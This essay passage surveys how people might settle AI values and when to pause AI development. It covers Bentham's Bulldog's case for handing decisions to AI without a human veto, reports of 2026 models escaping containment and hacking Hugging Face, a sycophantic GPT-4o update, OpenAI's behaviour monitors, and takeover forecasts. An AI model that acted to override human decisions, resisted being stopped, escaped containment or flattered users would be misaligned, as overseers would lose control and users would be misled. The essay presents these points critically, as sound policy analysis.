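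In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries how its models should behave, and compared their answers with its Model Spec. Participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they did not. Unlike the two academic projects, this exercise led directly to changes in a developer's rules. But it was closer to a survey than a deliberation, so it gives little evidence about what participants would have concluded after talking to one another.

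Ordinary software rarely encourages people to pause in this way. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) scored 134 interactive systems that researchers had published since 1996, rating each from 0 to 2 on seven qualities. These included whether the system let people set the pace, let them interpret things for themselves, and supported deeper thought. Only 20 met Akhtar's definition of reflective computing, and none scored strongly on all seven qualities. Of the 134 systems, 51 set the pace themselves, 74 supported only momentary use, and just 12 helped people go beyond describing an experience. Systems for persuasion and for working with AI scored lowest.

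Akhtar chose the systems by hand as notable examples, so these counts cannot show how common reflective design is. Akhtar also derived the seven qualities from what the same systems lacked, which makes low scores less surprising. Systems that let people set the pace scored much higher overall, but control over pace is one of the seven qualities. The study did not measure whether people who used the higher-scoring systems made better decisions.

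### Letting AI systems do the reflecting

People may reflect too slowly, or ignore the conclusions they reach. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humanity should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. These systems would study moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and would keep doing so after the handoff.

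If there are moral truths, the systems would try to find them and act on them. If there are none, they would look for a compromise between the views people would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose half of humanity would come to care about total welfare, 30% would see no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% would count an extra life as good only above a certain level of welfare. The systems would then decide like a parliament with seats in those proportions.

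Bentham's Bulldog expects future AI systems to be faster, more intelligent and more virtuous than people. Having them only advise people would not be enough, because people often fail to act on moral conclusions they accept. For example, many people who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. On this view, giving humans a veto over much wiser systems would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

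The argument also relies on very large differences in value between possible futures. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run by a compromise between moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that a world nobody steers would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. The unsteered world would then have less than 1% of the value of the best world. With gaps that large, even a small chance that AI systems would find the best future could outweigh many objections. But these guesses depend on the answers to some of the moral questions that the systems would have to settle.

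The post sets six conditions for a handover. People should have strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims and are good at philosophy. The systems should also be willing to revise their values, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, be intelligent enough to make the decisions, and have done well at less important work, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog says current systems lack stable preferences, so the proposal is not for immediate use.

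### What humans would give up

A handover would take most important decisions away from humans. Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, replies that nearly all future minds may be digital, and that a human government might ignore their interests. A compromise could let humans keep the solar system while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Notes for Forethought's interview with Adelstein mention several routes to a handover, including elected AI representatives and political rights for digital minds.

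*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* treats such rights as a dangerous mistake. Developers can in principle build a system that cares only about human well-being, which would turn down rights if offered them. Granting rights to a system with other aims could give it power it could not take for itself. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that no badly aligned system should have such power, so much of this dispute depends on how well people could check a system's aims before granting it rights.

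Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that a handover is irreversible by arguing that leaving power with humans can have irreversible effects too, since humans have often kept harmful institutions going for centuries. An early handover should ideally include a legal process for taking power back. But once much more capable systems hold power, that process works only if they comply, and the off-switch game gives reason to doubt that a system confident in its own judgement would. Humans who keep power, by contrast, can still hand it over later, as long as they have not ruined the future in the meantime.

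The chess analogy also assumes that someone can be better or worse at moral philosophy, which is the hardest point to establish. Anyone can see that Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins, but moral philosophy has no comparable result.

### Capable before wise

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, has long argued that metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works and makes progress, is a central problem for AI safety. *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* explains that humans have made philosophical progress but have no procedure that guarantees more of it. An AI system could therefore hold mistaken assumptions about ethics, decision theory or infinity and still have enough practical intelligence to cause an existential disaster.

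Suppose, for example, that the universe is infinite and already contains an infinite amount of both good and bad. If a system evaluated actions by adding up all the value in the universe, no action would change the total. The system might then treat every action as equally good, a mistake that more skill at engineering would not correct.

*Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* considers three ways to handle the philosophical problems involved in specifying values. People could solve the problems themselves and build the answers into a system, but that might take far too long. They could make the system rely on human philosophers without understanding how those philosophers reason, but it would then inherit any errors they make. Or they could understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it, which nobody yet knows how to do. Dai explains that a system shaping the whole universe would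 need a full solution to moral philosophy, because it would have to know which arrangements of matter are most valuable, while a system with a smaller job would need much less.

One question in Forethought's interview with Dai is whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. There is good reason to expect a lag, because developers can automatically reward a program that passes its tests or a proof that a computer has checked, but to reward good philosophy they have to rely on somebody's opinion of it. That opinion is another proxy, and strong training on it could produce arguments that persuade people without being sound.

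Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, giving about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that humans learned some philosophical truths even though evolution selected them for reproduction, and that developers could aim at philosophical skill directly. Street starts from the same fact about evolution but concludes that humans probably have no access to moral truths of that kind. If her argument is right, the comparison with humans is much less reassuring.

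One plan in *Can AI do philosophy?* depends on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reached the philosophers' conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. Errors could accumulate. If each generation had a 90% chance of grading the next soundly, ten in a row would do so only about 35% of the time. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the ideal Kantian might reason just as well as the ideal utilitarian, in which case better reasoning would not make them agree.

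The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed another plan. Developers would train several highly capable systems with different rules for forming beliefs, such as how much weight to give intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then put the philosophical questions to the systems that did best. This would at least filter out poor habits of reasoning. But a system could forecast extremely well and still start from the wrong moral intuitions, which no forecasting test would reveal.

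Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting the answers that different methods and systems agree on. Their agreement is stronger evidence when they are more independent of each other. Systems trained on much the same human writing could agree because they learned the same mistake.

Dai sees the shortage of competent philosophers as a sign that civilisation is not ready for advanced AI. Critics answer that the demand to understand philosophy first has no clear end, and could justify very damaging delays without producing a solution. A smaller task would be to work out which moral questions have no right answer. People would have to decide how to handle those questions before they delegated anything to AI systems, because even a cleverer reasoner could not find the answer for them.

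## What delay costs and how much time there is

While people work out what they value, they go without the benefits of advanced technology, and a less careful developer may act first. But acting too early risks an irreversible mistake. How long to wait depends on how much safer each extra year would make the outcome and on whose losses count.

### The cost of a year's delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) considered how many people very advanced technology could support. If humanity settled other star systems, an enormous number of people could live happy lives there, and each year of delay would lose a year of those lives. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, might conclude that technology should develop as fast as it can.

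Bostrom concluded instead that utilitarians should maximise safety, meaning the chance that settlement eventually happens. Suppose the future would last a billion years and each year would be equally good. A year's delay loses a billionth of that value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it. The cut is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, which is roughly the figure Bostrom gave.

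The same reasoning applies to permanent mistakes about values. If locking in a bad set of values would lose half of the future's worth, making that one percentage point less likely is worth a delay of 5 million years. But the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk. It would be a loss if nobody learned anything during that time, or if a worse government used it to take control.

### The people alive now

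The argument gives future people as much weight as people alive today. Someone who cares only about people alive today has much more reason to hurry, because many of them will die during a long delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes up this view. It compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

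In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded and kept everyone as healthy as a young adult, they would have about 1,400. If it kills everyone with probability p, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below about 97%. Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable. His fuller models allow for safety improving over time and for extra years of life being worth less the more of them a person has. They still suggest that high risks are often worth accepting.

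This formula compares launching now with never launching. Comparing it with launching next year gives a much more cautious answer. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If a launch today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, waiting a year improves the average living person's chance of surviving to benefit if the risk falls by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Even someone who ignores future generations should therefore wait while safety research is progressing quickly. For many of the cases he models, Bostrom favours moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

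People alive now also care about more than how long they live. Many would not accept a large risk to their children or to humanity's survival in exchange for extra centuries of life. A surgical patient can decline the operation, whereas a developer who launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Bostrom set aside the goal of minimising extinction risk for future work, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says finding the best overall timeline would require weighing other factors too.

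### When a rival may go first

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives an example of why a worried developer might carry on. Suppose the developer expects an 80% chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If it alone stopped, the chance would fall to 60%.

The calculation changes if stopping might persuade the competitor to stop too. If a joint slowdown had a 90% chance of going well, stopping first would be the better choice whenever the competitor was more than two-thirds likely to follow. The developer may also be wrong to think it is the more careful of the two. If its competitor makes the same estimates in its own favour, each will hurry because it distrusts the other, although at most one of them can be more careful.

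### Values can settle while people wait

People keep using existing AI systems while a new one is postponed. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay leaves the company's current models available. Those models reflect their developers' choices about what to encourage and refuse. Lock-in could happen by default, because people repeat ideas from a model in their own writing, and developers train the next model on that writing. Bob's conspiracy theories, which a system learned from him and then sustained, are a small example of this loop.

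Some evidence suggests that the loop exists. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues simulated it and studied real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The diversity of ideas in the conversations dropped suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but a change in who was using the models, or for what, might also explain it.

Users can also become attached to a system. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers.

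Developers do revise systems that are already in use. In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite the earlier protests, and it rewrote much of its Model Spec that October.

In all of these cases people could still change the values involved, so none is full lock-in. The cases are better evidence that a widely used system can narrow what people think about and become awkward to remove. Removing the system presumably gets harder as more jobs, laws and habits come to depend on it, so this risk can grow during a long wait.

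### The pauses of 2026

Two leading developers slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. The table gives the main pauses.

| Developer and date | What stopped | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold afterwards | To improve monitoring, alignment and security |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October | A model had escaped a restricted training environment |
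| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable | 14 days after training | To try out a limit on how fast AI speeds up AI research |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the August pause. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Early tests also suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), by 7 August OpenAI had already paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements.

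*Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI added automatic monitors meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. The monitors use about 20% as much computing hardware as the work they monitor. OpenAI also planned to improve its reward models so that training would discourage cyberattacks, which means repairing a proxy after it has failed.

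The September pause followed a separate escape, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates to 20 September. OpenAI described its wider precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the six-week training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. According to Rojas, the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment projects.

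Neither company cited the need to work out what people value as a reason for a pause. The passage in which Amodei announces the delay mentions only alignment and security, though better alignment could include deciding which values to train into a model. He comes closest in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. He presents the time for deliberation as an additional benefit, after arguing that developers should use the time for alignment.

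Developers can also work on values without pausing. OpenAI published its revised Model Spec four weeks after its September pause ended.

### How much time the pauses bought

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so when training starts in January, the company will have had six more weeks to improve its methods.

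Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay can use up much of one company's lead yet barely change when the technology arrives.

Waiting periods have more effect because they apply again to each new model. The next table shows estimated delays if developers kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

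| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's. He stresses that his figures are medians of very wide ranges.

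How much these delays matter depends on how much time is left, and forecasts vary widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and others are more sceptical. If Christiano is right, 37 days would add 10% to 20% to the time available, but would still be short even for people who think a long reflection could take weeks or months.

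### Stopping or slowing down

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland argues that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible, which would also show China that the United States was serious about an international deal. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

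He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work. He thinks many years are needed, much longer than America's lead over China, so he expects that reducing the risk to a very low level would require an agreement between the two countries. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it needs to stop the car.

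Of these plans, only a pause of many years would give people time to change their values through experience as well as argument. It is also the hardest to enforce, for the reasons Hanson gave against a long reflection. Unless the pause covered existing systems, people would keep adapting to them.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he expects great benefits from it. He also thinks developers can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies, along with limits on the pace of development, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that a government agency could extend.

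In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down AI development. They asked for the option to slow down, but did not say that anyone should use it yet.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that the same approach will be enough for superintelligence. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would provide about four months.

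### Using AI to reflect faster

Another plan is to accept that time is short and have AI systems help with the reflection by running public deliberations or studying moral arguments. If they made reflection ten times as fast, the 126 days gained from a 60-day waiting period would allow as much reflection as three and a half years do now.

Anthropic's 14-day wait bars a new model only from research on making future models more capable, so the company could use the model during those two weeks to help people examine their values.

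The speed-up would apply more to what Torges calls "learning" than to "becoming". The systems' moral reasoning may also lag behind their other skills. A system with subtly wrong values could mislead the people it was helping, and they would have less time to notice.

If people need AI help to reflect fast enough, a month of delay is worth more once capable systems exist. Amodei makes a similar point about alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. The argument is weaker for values, since people could have begun discussing those in 2023 without any model to study.

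Delaying later rather than now also works only if developers will still be able to stop. By then their systems may be doing most of the research, and a few weeks' lead could matter far more than it does now.
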